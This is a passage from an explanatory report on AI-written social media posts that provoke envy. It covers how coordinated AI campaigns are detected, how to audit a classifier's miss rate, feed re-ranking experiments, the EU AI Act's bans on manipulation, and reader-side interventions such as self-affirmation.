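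Grimme used GPT to write artificial messages, placed them in real streams of posts and compared several detectors. RoBERTa, an encoder, did best, and the combined scores showed clear patterns in the artificial campaigns. Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 American presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. The election result is harder to check because nobody has a complete record of who used AI. Many honest users also began writing with chatbots in those years, and they can respond to the same news at the same time, just as coordinated accounts do.

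*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) first identifies accounts that act together, then checks their posts for AI-generated text. In validation tests, 87% to 97% of the texts that its detector flagged were AI-generated. The researchers accepted that the detector would miss more AI text so that it would wrongly flag less human writing.

Coordination between accounts exposed fake grassroots campaigns before language models were common. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found very similar patterns in such campaigns on several continents. It attributes these patterns to paid workers who don't believe in the cause and so put little effort into giving each account its own personality or varying what it posts.

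Language models weaken this explanation because they can supply a hundred different personalities at almost no cost. But accounts meant to influence the same election still need to coordinate, since they all have to discuss it before the vote, whatever their style. A network meant only to spread envy would be harder to find, since its accounts could post about holidays, flats and promotions at any time of year.

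Platforms have removed whole networks of accounts. *KI-Kommentare täuschten Zustimmung vor* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports the removal of more than a thousand Instagram accounts that belonged to a commercial network and used automated comments to fake approval. X took down a network of 200,000 accounts, according to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

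### Auditing what the monitor misses

Campaign detection does not cover posts by real people, including the many that provoke comparison. Zhao and colleagues recommend that platforms check how often their monitoring software marks such posts as neutral. They also want auditors to find out whether the misses are concentrated in particular groups of users or topics, but they have not tried such an audit themselves.

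It would not be difficult to carry out. Take the earlier example of 1,000 posts, of which 100 provoke comparison. GPT-5 would flag 270 posts, 47 of them correctly, and leave 730 unflagged. The auditor draws a random sample of unflagged posts and has readers judge them. In a sample of 400, about 29 would provoke comparison, or 7.3%. Applied to all 730, that share gives an estimate of 53 missed posts, so

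miss rate = missed / (missed + caught) = 53 / (53 + 47) = 53%

With this sample size, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 42% to 60%, so a few hundred judgements are enough to show that a monitor misses around half of the posts it should find. If such posts were rarer, the auditor would need a larger sample.

The audit should also count false alarms, because a platform could otherwise score perfectly by flagging everything. Several readers should judge each post, since even similar readers often disagree. The auditor would need both teenage and adult readers to find out whether the monitor fails more often for teenagers than for adults.

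Platforms have little reason to publish unflattering figures, so outside pressure would probably be necessary. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess risks to users' mental well-being every year and to undergo independent audits. Regulators could ask for miss rates in these assessments and audits, though the law does not mention social comparison.

### Changing the order of the feed

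A platform that finds a distressing post can show it lower in the feed, where fewer people will see it, instead of deleting it.

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested a similar measure on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in 2012, Facebook omitted some posts with positive words from certain users' feeds and some posts with negative words from others'. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was 0.1 percentage points lower and the share of negative words was 0.04 points higher. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effect size was only about d = 0.02.

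In the Facebook experiment, hiding cheerful posts seemed to worsen users' moods, which suggests that such posts don't mainly make people envious. However, the words people publish are weak evidence of how they feel, and a small group of envious readers would hardly affect the average. The experiment also drew heavy criticism because Facebook had not asked users for their specific consent.

A more recent experiment had its participants' consent and did not need the platform's cooperation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) had 1,256 Americans install a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X for ten days before the 2024 election. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. The extension showed some participants more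 of these posts and others fewer.

Seeing fewer hostile posts made participants feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. The hostile posts also increased anger and sadness while people were using the feed. This is good evidence that the order of a feed affects emotions, but neither experiment targeted social comparison or AI-written text.

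The effect of re-ranking for comparison would depend on the quality of the classifier. Suppose the platform in the 1,000-post example moves every flagged post out of sight. With GPT-5's flags, the share of comparison-provoking posts among those still visible falls from 10% to 7.3%. With the best encoder's flags, it falls to 3.1%, but the encoder also hides 374 harmless posts. Hiding them is less severe than deleting them, since anyone who looks for them can still find them, but a small business that depends on its posts reaching people might find it just as harmful.

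Users could also choose what to filter. Someone who finds posts about other people's holidays upsetting after losing a job could ask for fewer of them, while another reader might enjoy them. Giving users this control would also avoid the objection that the platform is secretly managing their moods.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, and two of these prohibitions could cover emotional posts. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

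The ban on manipulation applies only if all of these conditions are met:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

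The ban on exploitation covers AI systems that take advantage of people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It applies even if the system uses no deceptive technique.

The Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions count psychological harm as well as physical and financial harm. Whether a harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe, lasting and reversible it is, and how vulnerable the people affected are. Google DeepMind's test used a much lower bar because, as Akbulut and colleagues explain, causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. A model's score on that test therefore does not show whether a use of the model would be illegal.

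A feed full of enviable posts would rarely meet these conditions, because envy is a feeling rather than a decision and upward comparison has small average effects in experiments. Readers in the Xiaohongshu experiment felt much more pity after sad posts, but the researchers measured no change in their behaviour and no lasting harm.

An invented hardship story that persuades readers to donate comes closer, because it is deceptive and people give money they would otherwise have kept. But if each reader loses five euros, the harm to each is slight, and prosecutors would probably find ordinary fraud law easier to apply.

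The strongest case would involve vulnerable people and a dangerous action. For example, a company might sell a diet programme by using a model to write admiring posts about extreme weight loss and directing them at teenagers who dislike their bodies. If some of the teenagers stopped eating properly, this could well fall under the ban, because the company would have exploited their age, changed their behaviour and endangered their health.

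The outcome is less clear if nobody planned this and a platform's recommendation system simply learned that such posts hold these teenagers' attention. Article 5 covers effects as well as aims, so the lack of a plan would not necessarily protect the platform. But a regulator would have to show that the AI system distorted the teenagers' behaviour and that the harm was reasonably likely to follow. This would be difficult because people who already feel bad may also seek out such posts. The Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, which could help the regulator when no single post does much damage.

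### What readers can do

One way readers can protect themselves is self-affirmation, which means thinking about personally important aspects of oneself so that a threat to self-esteem hurts less. Anthony Chen and Catalina Toma tested it in two preregistered experiments, summarised in the Stanford TIP Center's *When Self-Affirmation Meets Upward Social Comparison*.

In the first experiment, 197 people did a cognitive task and then used Instagram in one of four ways. Those who looked at their own profile or composed a post about themselves were less defensive than those who looked at a stranger's profile or composed an unrelated post. Looking at their own profile also improved people's mood, but composing a post did not, perhaps because they worried about how others would receive it.

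In the second study, with 220 people, some participants spent five minutes creating a post or story about themselves before browsing the account of someone they knew and considered more successful. They reported significantly less envy than the control group, apparently because creating it had made them think better of themselves.

The drawback of this as a public health measure is that a reader who protects herself by posting about her achievements gives her followers something new to envy. Looking through her own old posts would avoid this problem, but the second experiment did not test whether doing so reduces envy.

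Readers can also reflect on what makes their lives meaningful. *Meaning in life improves response to others' self-promotion* (Huh, Scopelliti and Myaeng, 2025) reports four preregistered studies of this approach with 1,599 people. In the first, 301 participants imagined that a former classmate had posted about a holiday at a luxury spa. Those who found their own lives more meaningful reported fewer negative emotions (a correlation of −0.19) and more positive ones (0.30).

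The second study, with 399 people, found a similar link to negative emotions (−0.21). Huh and colleagues attribute part of it to social comparison, because people with a stronger sense of meaning compare themselves with others less. But based on the published correlations, social comparison accounts for less than a tenth of the link. If a sense of meaning does protect people, it must do so mostly in some other way.

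The third study randomly assigned participants, so it is better evidence of cause and effect. One group of 259 people wrote about the meaning they had found in their lives, most often mentioning their families. Another 142 people wrote nothing. Both groups then read a friend's bragging post. On a seven-point scale, writing raised the first group's average sense of meaning from 5.11 a week earlier to 5.47, while the other group's hardly changed. Writing also improved the first group's emotional response to the post.

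Because the control group had no writing task, the improvement may have come from writing about anything pleasant, such as one's family, rather than from writing about meaning in particular. Participants also read the post straight after writing, so it is unknown how long the benefit lasts. Nor is it known whether people would keep up the exercise before opening an app they use many times a day.

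Participants in these experiments did not knowingly read any AI-written posts. Chen and Toma used the accounts of people whom participants knew, and Huh and colleagues attributed their posts to a friend or former classmate. Huh and colleagues did use GPT-4o, but to analyse what participants had written about meaning. The exercises should work in much the same way for machine-written posts if readers believe that a person wrote them. However, participants compared themselves with someone close to them, and a stranger's post may provoke a weaker reaction, leaving less for the exercises to protect against.

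Unlike either exercise, training requires the reader to recognise a harmful post. Laboratory studies have repeatedly found that a 30-second training video improves viewers' ability to spot emotional manipulation. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* describes two field studies that showed the video as an advertisement to American users of Twitter/X who had previously shared misinformation. Such training is best suited to posts that use alarming or outraged language. The beach post contains none, so even a viewer who had learned the lesson perfectly could read it as an ordinary account of a pleasant weekend.
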